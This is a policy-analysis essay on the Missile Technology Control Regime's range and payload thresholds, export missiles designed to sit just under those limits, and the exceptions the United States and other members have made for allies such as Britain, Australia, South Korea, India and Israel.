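### What counts as payload

The annex defines payload as the total mass that a system can carry or deliver and that is not used to maintain flight. The parts that count depend on the kind of vehicle:

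| Vehicle | What counts as payload |
|---|---|
| Ballistic missile with a separating re-entry vehicle | The re-entry vehicle with its own guidance and countermeasures; munitions, removable supports and arming mechanisms; separating decoys or jammers; the "bus" that releases the re-entry vehicles, except parts essential to the other stages |
| Ballistic missile whose re-entry vehicle does not separate | Munitions, removable supports, arming mechanisms and removable countermeasures |
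| Space launcher | Satellites and the adapters that join them to the rocket, including any small motors for moving them to their final orbit |
| Sounding rocket | Instruments and transmitters for the mission; removable recovery equipment, such as parachutes |
| Cruise missile | Munitions, removable supports, arming mechanisms, removable countermeasures and removable equipment that alters the missile's radar or heat signature |
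| Other unmanned aircraft | The same items as for a cruise missile, plus sensors and other mission equipment and removable recovery equipment |

The main way to understate a missile's payload is to count only the explosive. A seller might cite a 450 kg warhead when the brackets, fuze and decoys around it bring the total to 500 kg. Under the annex, the fuze counts as payload, and so do supports and countermeasures that can be removed without damaging the vehicle's structure. The removal condition also protects the exporter, because it prevents anyone from counting parts of the airframe as payload. Similarly, the entry for satellites and their adapters prevents the seller of a space launcher from counting the motor that moves a satellite into its final orbit as part of the rocket instead of the payload.

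These rules might not have settled the Black Shaheen's payload. Officials would still have to ask how far it could fly with 500 kg on board, as they would for a ballistic missile. For a cruise missile, the added weight itself may reduce range only slightly. In the drag calculation, adding 100 kg to a 1,300 kg missile flying at 4 km shortens its range by less than 2 per cent. But the heavier payload also has to fit, and it may need a new mounting, stronger wings or some of the space used for fuel.

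Governments can disagree about how much of that work to assume. *Nonproliferation* (2004), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found that members still differed after Warsaw over whether particular cruise missiles could be modified to fly farther. The definitions establish how to measure the range of a given design, but not which other designs an official should treat as the same missile. Inherent capability had already raised that question for ballistic missiles.

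### Storm Shadow and Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia's interest in Storm Shadow tested the new rules. According to Arms Control Wonk, Britain agreed in mid-2006 to upgrade Saudi Tornado aircraft, and that October British officials told American officials that the programme would probably include missiles like those sold to the UAE. The two sides met again before May 2007. An unnamed British source said the sale would need approval at the highest level of government, which meant the prime minister. Saudi Arabia was also negotiating to buy £20 billion worth of Typhoon fighters from Britain.

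In April 2007 a photographer in Britain photographed a Saudi aircraft carrying a Storm Shadow. Lewis concludes that the two governments reached a deal in late 2009. He bases this partly on £1.2 billion in orders that the arms company BAE later announced for a Tornado weapons contract, which industry sources said included the missile. Neither government had confirmed the sale when he wrote in 2011. CSIS still describes a reported purchase of 200 missiles in 2006 as unconfirmed, but it lists Saudi Arabia among the missile's owners and says later reports confirm test flights in 2011. The sale very probably happened, but its date, its size and the version of the missile are unclear.

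Britain could no longer use the sea-level calculation. If the Saudi missile resembled the Black Shaheen and the American estimate was right, its range under the 2002 rules was about 400 km. Britain might have argued that the missile could not carry 500 kg, or approved the sale as a rare exception within Category I. Neither government explained the decision, so we cannot tell whether Britain broke the guidelines. The lack of protest struck Lewis most. He had expected an outcry, since the United States had fought the UAE sale and then pushed for a definition that would prevent another. He could not find out whether the Americans had privately agreed to the Saudi sale.

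The Black Shaheen dispute was partly about measurement, because one side calculated the missile's range at sea level and the other at altitude. A common method could remove that difference. But the dispute was also about willingness to sell. Britain's defence ministry had turned down GEC-Marconi's first design because its range was too easy to extend, so British officials knew well before 2002 that a cruise missile's advertised range might not be its limit. France and Britain also completed the UAE sale while the measurement was still in dispute, though they could have waited for an agreed method.

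Members had long been more willing to sell cruise missiles than ballistic ones. Gormley and McMahon found that by the mid-1990s France had reportedly sold ballistic missiles to one developing country and anti-ship cruise missiles to nearly 30. The United States had supplied short-range ballistic missiles to three developing countries and anti-ship cruise missiles to more than a dozen. Most of these cruise missiles were well below the Category I threshold, so the sales broke no rule. But governments that saw cruise missiles as ordinary military exports had less reason to refuse to sell a larger one.

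A better definition can still make it harder for a government to justify a sale. Before the 2002 Warsaw definitions, a government could present a missile like the Black Shaheen as a routine export with a range of less than 300 km. Afterwards, it had to dispute the payload or claim a rare exception and accept its conditions. But the definitions don't limit how often a government may make such exceptions.

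## Missiles built to stay just under the limit

The M-11 fell in Category I because its owner could extend its range by fitting a lighter warhead. Makers of newer ballistic missiles have avoided this by advertising a range just under 300 km and a payload at or just under 500 kg. The Russian-Indian cruise missile BrahMos has a similar range and a much lighter warhead.

| Missile | Seller | Export version | Home version | Buyers |
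|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iskander-E | Russia | 280 km, 480 kg | 400–500 km, 480–700 kg | Armenia, Algeria |
| M20 | China | 280 km, 480 kg | over 400 km (estimate) | possibly Qatar |
| BP-12A | China | 280 km, 480 kg | unclear | Qatar |
| Khan | Turkey | 280 km, 470 kg | 280 km, 450 kg | Indonesia |
| CTM-290 | South Korea | 290 km, 490–500 kg | 180 km | Poland |
| BrahMos | India and Russia | 290 km, 200–300 kg | 450–800 km | Philippines; agreements with Vietnam and Indonesia |

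A payload just below 500 kg protects the seller from the argument used against the M-11. The state arms exporter Rosoboronexport lists a payload of 480 kg on its page *ISKANDER-E Tactical Ballistic Missile System*. To test the missile's inherent capability at 500 kg, an official would have to add 20 kg, and the formula used for the M-11 then gives a range of about 275 km. A lighter warhead would extend the range past 300 km, but the payload would still be under 500 kg. If the advertised figures are true, no change of warhead can put the Iskander-E in Category I.

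Russia seems to have planned early for exports that would stay within the MTCR's range and payload limits. International Crisis Group's *The New South Korean Missile Guidelines and Future Prospects for Regional Stability* (2012) describes Russian export missiles designed to fit those limits, and notes that Russia displayed the export Iskander in 1999, five years before finishing its flight tests.

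### Real limits and cosmetic ones

An advertised range of 280 km may be the farthest the missile can fly, in which case the seller is complying honestly. But the missile may also be capable of a longer range and have only a superficial limit that the buyer could easily remove.

The export Iskander could be a weaker missile than the Russian army's version, or the same missile limited by software. CSIS's *9K720 Iskander (SS-26)* gives the army's version a range of up to 500 km and a launch weight of about 3,750 kg. Rosoboronexport lists the export version at 3,800 kg, nearly the same. Because range rises with the square of speed, the export missile must be travelling about 25 per cent slower when its motor burns out. Russia could achieve this with less propellant and a heavier casing, or it could sell the same motor with software that rejects distant targets. Under the State Department's energy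 test, the software-limited missile would belong in Category I, because its motor could still carry 500 kg nearly 500 km.

The published weights don't show which method Russia used. CSIS also reports that both versions fly a flattened trajectory, but the MTCR measures range on the trajectory that gives the longest range. If 280 km is how far the missile flies on the flattened trajectory, its range under the MTCR's rules is longer.

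China's M20 raises the same doubt. According to CSIS's *DF-12 / M20*, China designed it for export and first offered it in 2011, then adopted it for its own army in 2013. Estimates put the range of the domestic versions above 400 km. China has never joined the MTCR, but in 2012 its sales representatives were also marketing the BP-12A at exactly 280 km and 480 kg, according to the Arms Control Association's *Qatar Displays Chinese Missile* (2018). The association wrote that selling it to Qatar did not appear to breach the regime's limits. CSIS lists Qatar as an owner of the M20, but the launchers that Qatar paraded looked like those for the BP-12A, so there may have been only one sale. Mitzer and Oliemans (2021) mention rumours that the BP-12A flies somewhat beyond 300 km, but doubt that this would matter much in the Gulf, where Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates own longer-range missiles.

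Turkey's Khan is the most likely case of honest compliance. The manufacturer's page, Roketsan's *Khan Missile*, gives it a range of 280 km. Turkey calls its own version Bora, and Shaikh's *Turkey Tests Indigenous Bora Ballistic Missile* reports that it hit a target at sea 280 km away in a test. The matching figures make it less likely that Turkey kept a longer-range version for itself, although the test proves only that the missile can fly at least that far. Turkey has also tested a newer missile, the Tayfun, which TurDef's *Indonesia Becomes First International Customer of Roketsan's Khan* suggests is a longer-range version of the same design.

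### BrahMos before and after 2016

India's defence research agency owns 50.5 per cent of BrahMos Aerospace, and the Russian firm NPO Mashinostroyenia owns the rest. The company makes a cruise missile that flies at nearly three times the speed of sound. Russia, an MTCR member, supplied the core technology to India, which was then outside the regime, and the partners advertised a range of 290 km. The missile's warhead of 200 to 300 kg put it far below the Category I payload threshold. Category II also covers complete missiles that can fly 300 km with any payload, but the advertised range was 10 km below that limit.

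Colonel-General Anatoly Mazurkevich, who ran international cooperation at the Russian defence ministry, told the Press Trust of India that Moscow was "not keen" on selling BrahMos to third countries. One reason he gave, in remarks that Arms Control Wonk quoted in 2011, was that a buyer could easily extend the missile's range beyond 290 km. He said that Russia had nuclear weapons and was not worried for itself, but that a longer-range BrahMos might threaten India and other friends.

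India joined the MTCR in June 2016, and Janes reports that the range of BrahMos was extended afterward. Janes estimates that the extended air-launched version flies 450 to 500 km, compared with 290 km for the original. In August 2026 Business Standard put the range of BrahMos in Indian service at 450 to 800 km. The regime restricts what its members export but leaves them free to build longer-range missiles for themselves.

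This supports Mazurkevich only partly. India makes most of the missile and works with its Russian designers, so it can modify the missile in ways that an ordinary customer can't. The 800 km version also has a modified engine, so it is a different missile from the one on sale. The increase to 450 km is more relevant. If the original airframe already had the fuel and engine for that distance, the 290 km limit was cosmetic. If India had to fit new hardware, a buyer would have to do the same.

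The export version still has the original range. *The Questions That Need to Be Asked as BrahMos Emerges* (The Wire, July 2026) refers to export contracts for "the current 290-km BrahMos variant". The Philippines ordered three shore batteries in January 2022 for about $375 million, and India delivered the first in April 2024. *BrahMos exports to cross $600 mn* (Senjo M R, 2026) reports that India's defence secretary, Rajesh Kumar Singh, said in October 2026 that India also had contracts or agreements with Indonesia and Vietnam.

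The details of these newer deals are unclear. *After Philippines & Vietnam, BrahMos export queue swells* (Rana, 2026) describes the Indonesian agreement as a memorandum covering two batteries, with contracts to follow, while The Wire describes missiles for Indonesia's Sukhoi fighters. Rana also quotes Singh as saying that the Vietnamese deal had "already been signed", but The Wire notes that nobody had announced a contract. Hindustan Times' *BrahMos supplied to Philippines, agreement with Vietnam; other SE Asian nations keen* (2026) reports that by November the head of BrahMos Aerospace was also speaking of an agreement with Vietnam.

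India may soon offer a BrahMos missile with a range of more than 290 km. The Week's *India open to selling BrahMos-ER with 400 km range to the Philippines* (2026) relays another outlet's report that India would consider selling the Philippines the extended-range version. If its warhead weighed 300 kg or less, the missile would probably fall in Category II, and India could approve the sale after an ordinary case-by-case review. The missile's advertised range would be far over the threshold, but its light payload would keep it out of Category I.

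### South Korea's 500 km ceiling

South Korea has gone furthest with this approach, though its best-known export missile, the CTM-290, began as an attempt to stay within both thresholds. It is a variant of the KTSSM, a missile for destroying North Korean bunkers. According to Army Recognition, the first version of the KTSSM has a range of 180 km, and the manufacturer extended this to about 290 to 295 km for the CTM-290. Poland ordered the CTM-290 in April 2024 in a deal worth about $1.6 billion.

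This missile has very little margin below the Category I threshold. Defence24's *Poland Signs Contract to Procure More Homar-K Systems* gives it a 500 kg warhead and a total weight of around 1.5 tonnes. Assuming 850 kg of that is propellant, removing 16 kg of payload would extend its range from 290 to 300 km. If the fuze and removable supports brought the total payload to 516 kg, the missile could therefore carry 500 kg to 300 km and would fall in Category I.

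In August 2024 South Korea reportedly decided to let its companies export missiles with ranges of up to 500 km instead of 300 km. Kim, in *South Korea to extend export missile range*, cites unnamed industry sources, who said that the National Security Council had approved the change after customers in the Middle East asked for longer-range missiles. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia had bought Chunmoo, the truck-mounted launcher that fires the CTM-290. A defence researcher quoted in the article expected companies to extend the range by fitting lighter warheads. Other experts warned of a conflict with the MTCR, but a military official replied that multiple rocket launchers fall under Category II, where the buyer's intentions matter.

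The official's answer is right for a missile that cannot carry 500 kg to 300 km, no matter how far it flies with a lighter load. For such missiles, South Korea's old ceiling was stricter than the regime's presumption of denial required. The answer is wrong for a missile that could still reach 300 km if the buyer refitted a 500 kg warhead.

The same formula, with the same assumed propellant mass, shows what lighter warheads would do for the CTM-290:

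| Payload | Range |
|---|---|
| 500 kg | 290 km (reported) |
| 400 kg | about 360 km |
| 300 kg | about 465 km |
| 275 kg | about 500 km |

South Korea could therefore reach its new ceiling without changing the motor, by cutting the warhead's weight almost in half. Such a missile would be no closer to Category I than the CTM-290 is now, because it would still fly only 290 km with a 500 kg payload.

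The first known order for a 500 km missile may not work this way. The Norwegian Defence Materiel Agency's *New contract with Hanwha Aerospace to procure long-range precision fires* announces a contract of 30 January 2026 for Chunmoo launchers and missiles with ranges of up to 500 km. Cranny-Evans (2026), in *Norway picks Hanwha and Chunmoo for long-range fires*, thinks the longest-range missile is probably the new CTM-X, also called the CTM-500, and estimates its payload at about 80 per cent of the CTM-290's, which would be roughly 400 kg.

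If a missile about as heavy as the CTM-290 can carry 400 kg for 500 km, the formula gives it a range of about 400 km with 500 kg, and at least 320 km whatever masses are assumed. By the test the United States applied to the M-11, that would put the missile in Category I. The payload figure is approximate, and the real warhead may be light enough to keep the missile out of that category. If it is not, either South Korea would have to treat the Norwegian sale as one of the regime's rare exceptions, or it is reading the rule more loosely than the United States did with China.

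### A ceiling and a target

The number of missiles with ranges of 280 or 290 km is good evidence that the rule constrains missile ranges. There is no obvious military reason to stop at 280 km, and the Russian army wanted a missile that could fly up to 500 km. If the Iskander-E really is limited to 280 km, Armenia and Algeria received missiles with little more than half that range. The threshold has also influenced countries outside the regime. China still applies it to missiles it sells abroad, and India accepted it for BrahMos until 2016.

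The clustering also supports a less flattering reading, that manufacturers use the threshold as a design target. They can build the most capable missile that avoids the presumption of denial, much as chip designers later built AI chips to fit export limits. The CTM-290 fits this reading best, because its maker added some 110 km to the range of an existing missile and stopped just short of 300 km. Buyers can use the threshold too, by asking for the most capable missile that a supplier can easily approve.

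A missile built to stay just under the limit is hardly less dangerous than one just over it. The Iskander-E's advertised range is 20 km, or 7 per cent, below the limit, and its payload is 4 per cent below. It could still carry the lightest warhead in the Livermore estimate, and a 20 km shorter range would rarely stop a country from hitting a large city.

Both readings can be true, because the rule affects manufacturers differently depending on where they start. Russia already had a longer-range design, so the rule seems to have held down the range of the exported Iskander. South Korea's manufacturer started at 180 km, so the rule gave it a longer range to aim for. A list of missiles on the market cannot show which effect has been larger, because it leaves out the sales that governments refused and the weaker missiles that buyers would otherwise have accepted.

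South Korea's change of policy is more direct evidence that customers were willing to pay for missiles with a longer range than the old 300 km ceiling allowed. Gulf customers had asked for a longer range while the ceiling was in force. After Seoul reportedly raised it, Norway chose Chunmoo partly because no other commercial bidder could offer a comparable range.

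## Exceptions made for allies

South Korea and Norway both belong to the MTCR, but that does not exempt a missile sale between them. The MTCR's Guidelines cover transfers "to any destination" outside the exporting government's control and contain no general exemption for members or allies. The MTCR's website adds that membership does not entitle a government to buy missile technology from another or oblige it to sell any, and that members should show the same restraint towards each other as towards everyone else.

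In practice, members trusted each other more than that from early on. Ozga found in 1994 that some governments made it easier for fellow members to buy goods with both civilian and military uses, because they assumed any country that had joined shared their worries about proliferation. The United States required guarantees about end use from every buyer except Canada, but in September 1993 the Clinton administration adopted a policy to give members more access too. Soviet officials had already complained in 1989 that the regime did not restrict transfers among its members.

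A country needed more than general trust to obtain a Category I missile. Britain could rely on an agreement older than the regime, while other buyers of American cruise missiles probably needed the clause that allows rare exceptions. India and Israel acquired a special status. South Korea negotiated with the United States over the range of its own missiles. Since January 2025, US policy has favoured trusted partners.

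### Trident and Tomahawk

The largest exception is Trident II, the American submarine-launched missile that carries Britain's nuclear warheads. It flies thousands of kilometres, so it is plainly a Category I system. Britain obtains it under the Polaris Sales Agreement of 1963. The two governments amended that agreement in 1980 to cover the first version of Trident, according to US Navy Strategic Systems Programs, which manages the missiles. The UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Exchange of Notes* (1983) extended the arrangement to Trident II from 19 October 1982, six weeks before Reagan's directive on missile exports and more than four years before the MTCR.

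When a member of parliament asked in May 1990 whether the regime covered Trident, which Britain was buying, the defence minister Archie Hamilton agreed that the missile fell within the regime's range and payload parameters. But he said that acquiring it was not inconsistent with preventing proliferation, because Britain was already a nuclear-weapon state (Hansard, 1990).

Officials later gave Parliament's Defence Committee a more legalistic reason, in a memorandum reproduced in the Acronym Institute's *The Future of the Strategic Nuclear Deterrent*. They wrote that an "aide memoire" attached to the MTCR preserves any agreement that came into force before 1997 and so allows, for example, Category I transfers between NATO members. The date is probably an error for 1987, since a 1997 cut-off would also have protected deals members made during the regime's first decade.

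Hamilton's reason addresses the danger that the thresholds stand in for, because selling Trident to Britain does not create a new nuclear power. The memorandum's reason depends only on dates, so it would equally protect an old agreement with a dangerous buyer. It also seems very broad. The Polaris agreement specifically covers missile supply, but if NATO membership is enough, the aide-memoire amounts to a standing exemption for a whole alliance, which the published Guidelines do not mention.

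The United States still supplies Britain under this arrangement. In 2024 it was leasing Trident II missiles to Britain and exporting re-entry vehicles, another Category I item, for the British warheads, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The prohibition on transfer*.

Among conventional weapons, the main exception is the Tomahawk cruise missile, which flies about 1,600 km with a warhead of roughly 450 kg. Raising the load to the Category I threshold of 500 kg would shorten the range of a missile this heavy by about 5 per cent at most, so the Tomahawk very probably belongs in Category I if the heavier load fits. The United States agreed to sell Tomahawks to Britain in 1995, and for almost three decades the British navy was the only foreign one to have them. The United States then approved a sale to Australia in 2023, Japan agreed in January 2024 to buy up to 400, and a sale to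 the Netherlands was approved in 2025. By then Poland had also ordered the JASSM-ER, an American air-launched missile with a similar warhead and a range of more than 900 km.

Australia and Japan are outside NATO, so the exemption that British officials described would not obviously cover them. The remaining option is the clause that allows transfers on rare occasions. The United States notifies other members before a Category I transfer, but the regime keeps its records confidential, so nobody outside the member governments can tell how often they have used the clause. Ford wrote in 2020 that members had "not been very forthcoming" about cases where they considered the presumption of denial rebutted, and that most observers had come to treat the presumption as a simple prohibition.

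This secrecy makes it harder to judge whether an exception was justified. Australia, Japan, the Netherlands and Poland have no nuclear weapons and belong to the NPT, so Washington could make a good case for each sale. If it published its reasoning, other exporters would have a standard to meet. Now, an exporter can cite a sale and ignore the conditions behind it.

### India and Israel

Membership in the regime can matter as much as any single purchase. The United States made several applicants give up their Category I missiles before it would support their membership. Argentina announced in May 1991 that it would cancel its Condor II missile, and joined in 1993. Spector writes that South Africa also had to end its satellite-launcher programme, because it could have converted the launcher into a missile. By 2003 the membership criteria required applicants to forgo offensive Category I missiles.

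India joined in June 2016 without giving up any missiles. It had nuclear weapons and had tested a ballistic missile with a range of at least 3,500 km. Spector considers this consistent with the treatment of the United States, Britain, France and Russia, which also kept their missiles. But the NPT recognises those four as nuclear-weapon states, and India has never signed it.

India was once among the regime's most prominent critics and called it discriminatory. In February 1991 A.P.J. Kalam, who led India's guided missile programme, said that one of the programme's aims was to combat the regime. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation suggests that India may have decided to join partly because membership can help legitimise a country's existing long-range missiles in the eyes of other members.

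India's admission can reasonably be defended on the grounds that the MTCR governs what countries sell, and restraint matters most from a country that has advanced missiles to sell. India would almost certainly have stayed out if the members had required it to scrap its nuclear deterrent first. The same argument could support admitting China, whose application the members have not approved. Spector attributes the delay to China's failure to implement the guidelines effectively, so the members could say that they judged both countries by their conduct as exporters. That does not explain why Argentina and South Africa had to disarm, since either could have kept its missiles and declined to sell them.

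Israel's special standing began with a sanctions case. In November 1990 Congress passed a law requiring the president to penalise companies and governments that traded MTCR-controlled goods between countries outside the regime. If Washington recognised a country as an adherent, meaning one that followed the rules without joining, the law no longer treated it as an outsider.

The United States concluded in 1991 that Israel had been helping South Africa develop ballistic missiles. On 27 September it sanctioned Armscor, South Africa's state arms company, barring it for two years from American government contracts and from buying controlled American goods. A week later Israel promised to follow the MTCR's rules by the end of the year, and in exchange Washington waived sanctions on Israel. According to press reports cited by Ozga, Israel had hoped to delay until the end of 1992, when it would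 have completed its missile agreements with South Africa and China.

South Africa's foreign minister, Pik Botha, called the Armscor sanctions unfair. His complaint seems reasonable, since Washington penalised Armscor but excused Israel, the seller. Israel did give a pledge in return, however, and the United States lifted sanctions on China a few months later on similar terms. Israel had the advantage of being able to make its pledge before any penalty took effect.

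Israel gave this pledge to Washington. The MTCR has had its own procedure for becoming a formal adherent since 2014, but by 2018 only Estonia, Kazakhstan and Latvia had completed it. Israel's bilateral promise still exempts it from possible sanctions under the US Arms Export Control Act. It does not give Israel access to the most capable American missiles, and Spector reported in 2018 that the United States supplied no Category I items to Israel, or to India after it joined the MTCR. Special status was more useful to both countries for protection and recognition than for buying missiles.

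### South Korea's rising ceiling

The MTCR does not require countries to limit the missiles they build for themselves, but South Korea accepted such a limit in a separate agreement with the United States. For two decades, the agreement's range limit was below the MTCR threshold.

NTI's *South Korea Missile Overview* traces the bargain to 1972, when the United States let South Korea copy the Nike Hercules, an American air-defence missile, on condition that the copy had a range of no more than 180 km and a payload of no more than 500 kg. The two governments formalised the deal in a memorandum in 1979, after South Korea had tested the missile. The United States was worried about secret nuclear work under President Park Chung-hee and used access to its technology as leverage. That range was enough to hit Pyongyang, about 150 km from the demilitarised zone, but not the missile bases and weapons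 factories farther north.

| Year | Limit on ballistic missiles | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1979 | 180 km with 500 kg | American technology in return for restraint |
| 2001 | 300 km with 500 kg | North Korea's longer-range missiles; South Korea's entry to the MTCR |
| 2012 | 800 km with 500 kg, or 550 km with 1,000 kg | North Korean attacks in 2010 and continued rocket launches |
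| 2017 | 800 km with any payload | North Korea's nuclear and missile tests |
| 2020 | Unchanged, but solid-fuel space launchers allowed | Cheaper launches of surveillance satellites |
| 2021 | None | A show of confidence in South Korea and the alliance |

The change to 300 km took 20 rounds of talks, which began in 1995 after North Korea had developed the 1,000 km Nodong. The Americans wanted to inspect missile factories and receive information before each stage of research, development, production and deployment. They also insisted on disclosure of civilian rocket work and a ban on research into longer-range missiles.

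They had some reason for suspicion. International Crisis Group describes an April 1999 test of a South Korean missile that American analysts believed could fly far beyond 180 km. It reportedly climbed to 35 km and landed 40 km away. By the simple range formula, the speed needed for that flight would carry a missile only about 75 km on the best trajectory, so the analysts must have relied on other evidence, perhaps the size of the motor.

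President Kim Dae-jung asked Bill Clinton for a 500 km limit that July, and Clinton refused. International Crisis Group, NTI and the Carnegie Endowment's *Solid Ambitions* (2020) all date the 300 km agreement to 2001, when South Korea joined the MTCR, although Defense News' *US lifts missile restrictions on South Korea, ending range and warhead limits* dates it to 1997.

In 2010 North Korea sank a South Korean warship, the Cheonan, and shelled Yeonpyeong Island. President Lee Myung-bak then pressed for missiles that could reach all of North Korea from well inside the South. Barack Obama did not agree when Lee asked in March 2012, but Lee had made an 800 km range such a public priority that American negotiators found it very hard to negotiate a lower figure. According to International Crisis Group, South Korea was ready by October to abandon the limits altogether, and Washington could not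 have stopped it.

The sliding scale agreed in 2012 lowered the permitted range for heavier warheads by about as much as a single missile's range would fall when carrying them. Suppose a missile with 4,000 kg of propellant and 900 kg of casing, guidance and structure flies 800 km with a 500 kg payload. The formula used for the M-11 gives it a range of about 560 km with 1,000 kg, close to the 550 km agreed for that payload. South Korea therefore did not need a second, more powerful design to use the heavier allowance. A payload of 1,000 kg was also the top of the Livermore laboratory's 1983 estimate for the weight of a first nuclear warhead, and 550 km was still enough to reach all of North Korea.

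Removing the payload limit in 2017 also weakened the range limit. Donald Trump and Moon Jae-in kept the 800 km ceiling, but South Korea could now build a missile powerful enough to carry a very heavy warhead that far. It began testing such a missile, the Hyunmoo-4, in 2020. Press reports gave it a payload of 2,000 kg at 800 km, and the Carnegie Endowment notes that it would fly more than 1,000 km with half that payload. The agreement still restricted the range that South Korea could officially deploy, but it had largely stopped restricting how far the country's missiles were able to fly.

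In July 2020 the United States and South Korea removed limits on solid fuel in South Korean space launchers. South Korea wanted to watch the North with its own satellites. Its deputy national security adviser, Kim Hyun-chong, compared launching a small satellite on a liquid-fuel rocket to delivering a bowl of noodles in a ten-ton truck. Solid motors are also better suited to missiles, because an army can store them ready to fire.

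Moon and Joe Biden ended the guidelines on 21 May 2021. Moon said this showed the alliance was solid, and his defence ministry said it showed American trust in South Korea as a model of non-proliferation. Some observers thought Washington also wanted a stronger ally against China.

None of these changes breached the MTCR, but the 2012 change was hard to reconcile with the regime's membership policy. South Korea had joined under a limit of 300 km with 500 kg, and 11 years later the United States agreed to a range well over twice as long. International Crisis Group warned that the deal could further weaken an already weak regime, and China also said it could damage non-proliferation efforts.

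### Did restraint push Seoul towards Russia?

International Crisis Group argues that the United States succeeded in holding back South Korean missiles, which eventually led Seoul to look for the technology in Russia. Wilson and Swope (2025), in *Missile Technology Control Regime Reform*, make a similar claim about space rockets. Both treat this result as a drawback of refusing an ally.

The claim is better supported for space rockets. American officials kept denying launcher technology to South Korea after South Korea joined the MTCR, and in 2004 Seoul signed an aerospace cooperation agreement with Moscow. The refusal sent South Korea to another member of the regime, since Russia had joined in 1995.

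The evidence is weaker for military missiles. Russia owed South Korea money from loans made in 1991 and offered weapons in place of cash, so Seoul had a reason to take Russian arms whatever Washington's policy was. A South Korean procurement official did say that the programme had yielded technology that France and the United States would not sell. A businessman who won a contract to scrap Russian intercontinental missiles says he shipped engines and other parts to South Korean intelligence from 1998 onwards. He went public after his own government refused to help him return to Russia. South Korea's Hyunmoo-2 missile looks like the Russian Iskander, but International Crisis Group acknowledges there is no conclusive proof of a connection.

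The limits also pushed South Korea towards cruise missiles, which were not subject to the same range restrictions. NTI gives this as one reason why Seoul began to concentrate on them in the 1990s. By 2009 it had reportedly deployed one with a range of 1,000 km, while its ballistic missiles were still limited to 300 km.

### The policy for trusted partners

President Biden signed a memorandum on 3 January 2025, in his last weeks in office, changing how the United States applies the MTCR. The White House announced it four days later. The new guidance calls for "increased flexibility" in reviewing exports of certain Category I military missiles, drones and space launchers to partners with strong export controls. It also allows case-by-case review of launcher technology exports to selected foreign space programmes, both government and commercial. The first Trump administration had already relaxed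 its export policy on slower drones in 2020.

Wilson and Swope welcome the guidance. They argue that American officials had turned a presumption of denial into a policy of denial, even for close allies with no nuclear, chemical or biological weapons programmes. The United States had also refused to encourage any space-launch programme begun after 1987, including those of fellow members. They write that no other government interpreted its commitments this strictly, and that the strictness therefore hurt the United States and its partners without much benefit to non-proliferation.

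At first it was unclear which countries would benefit. The White House mentioned AUKUS, the defence partnership of Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the national security adviser announced the policy during a visit to India. Wilson and Swope propose a much longer list that includes all NATO members, Japan, South Korea, Israel, Taiwan, India and Ukraine. They would not require MTCR membership, because that would exclude Israel and Taiwan.

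The new missile policy also depended on other regulations. Australia and Britain passed export-control laws similar to the American one, and in return most American arms-export requirements no longer apply within AUKUS (Heritage Foundation, 2026). But that exemption excluded a list of technologies, and Wilson and Swope wrote in March 2025 that officials would have to remove items from the list before AUKUS partners could benefit fully from the policy.

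Whether the guidance fits the MTCR's rules depends on how officials use it. The Guidelines already require case-by-case review of every listed export, but for Category I items that review must start from the strong presumption to deny. Wilson and Swope think a government should set the presumption aside when that is in the American interest. Almost any large arms sale to an ally could pass that test. Ford had described a stricter one when defending the 2020 drone policy, in which an exporter needs a compelling reason and must justify the sale by the regime's non-proliferation factors.

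Joint production is harder to reconcile with the regime. Wilson and Swope hope the policy will let allies make more American-designed weapons under licence. But the ban on exporting Category I production facilities applies to allies too, and the MTCR calls it the only absolute prohibition in the Guidelines. An ally could perhaps build its own factory and import only designs and parts, but the ban would stop an American company from supplying the specially designed plant for a complete Category I missile.

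### Judging the buyer as well as the missile

The argument for exceptions is that range and payload measure only part of the danger. A Tomahawk would fly as far for Australia as for a government seeking nuclear weapons, but Australia has no nuclear warhead to put on it. Spector argues that if a country has convincingly given up weapons of mass destruction, its long-range missiles pose no immediate proliferation problem, though they can still destabilise a region. On this view, the rule covers too many buyers, and an exception for a trustworthy one corrects that. It also lets allies defend themselves against countries such as North Korea, which the rule has not restrained.

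This works only if governments can tell which buyers will remain safe. Alliance with the United States is an uncertain guide. Washington first limited South Korea's missiles because it feared that South Korea, an ally, was seeking nuclear weapons. When Washington agreed to the 800 km range in 2012, polls consistently found that about two-thirds of South Koreans favoured having nuclear weapons of their own. South Korea has stayed in the NPT, so the exception has not led to the nuclear programme that the 1979 limit was meant to prevent. But a missile can remain in service for decades after the government that promised to use it responsibly has left office.

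The argument against exceptions is that they lead other countries to see the rule as political. India called the regime discriminatory until the members admitted it on favourable terms, and South Africa saw the United States excuse South Africa's own supplier. Exceptions also make it harder to refuse a sale on the missile's specifications alone, because once the United States has a list of trusted partners, a refusal implies that it does not trust the buyer enough.

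Other exporters have favored partners too. France and Britain sold the Black Shaheen to the United Arab Emirates over American objections, and Russia, also a member, has partners that Washington considers dangerous. Wilson and Swope cite an American warning that Moscow intended to share advanced space technology with North Korea, and they propose working around Russia or forming a new group without it. If each government may decide for itself which partners are safe, the presumption of denial restrains only sales to countries the seller already distrusts.

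It is hard to show that American exceptions have caused other countries to sell more. China was supplying Pakistan with missiles for its own strategic and commercial reasons, and Russia did not need the Tomahawk sales as a precedent for helping North Korea. India, which had complained of discrimination, eventually joined the regime. There is stronger evidence that exceptions affected argument and bargaining. Soviet officials cited trade among members as a defect in the rules, and South Korea won successive increases in its missile limits by pointing to a threat that Washington also took seriously. An exception based on published criteria, such as NPT membership and a good export record, would be easier to defend against these complaints than one based on friendship, but it would exclude India and Israel.

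## Technology the two numbers did not foresee

Members made exceptions for allies one buyer at a time, but changes in technology mattered for every buyer because they altered what a missile of a given range and payload could do. The 500 kg and 300 km thresholds depended on four assumptions about 1980s weapons: the payload to fear was a heavy nuclear warhead, the countries of concern could not aim missiles accurately, an unmanned aircraft was in effect a missile, and only a large vehicle could do strategic damage.

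### Light warheads

After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had designed chemical and biological warheads for several of its missiles. A country's first nuclear bomb will be heavy, but the MTCR handbook's *Other Rocket and UAV Systems* explains that chemical and biological weapons have no comparable minimum weight. No payload threshold can therefore separate missiles that could carry them from those that could not.

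The members began work on a response at their Washington meeting in November 1991. They made their decision in July 1992 and formally adopted new Guidelines on 7 January 1993, according to a written answer by Douglas Hogg (Hansard, 1993). The State Department spokesman, Richard Boucher, explained the change by saying that chemical and biological weapons were "small and light, unlike nuclear weapons for which this was originally designed" (Dybvik, 1993, *MTCR Targets Biological, Chemical-Capable Missiles*).

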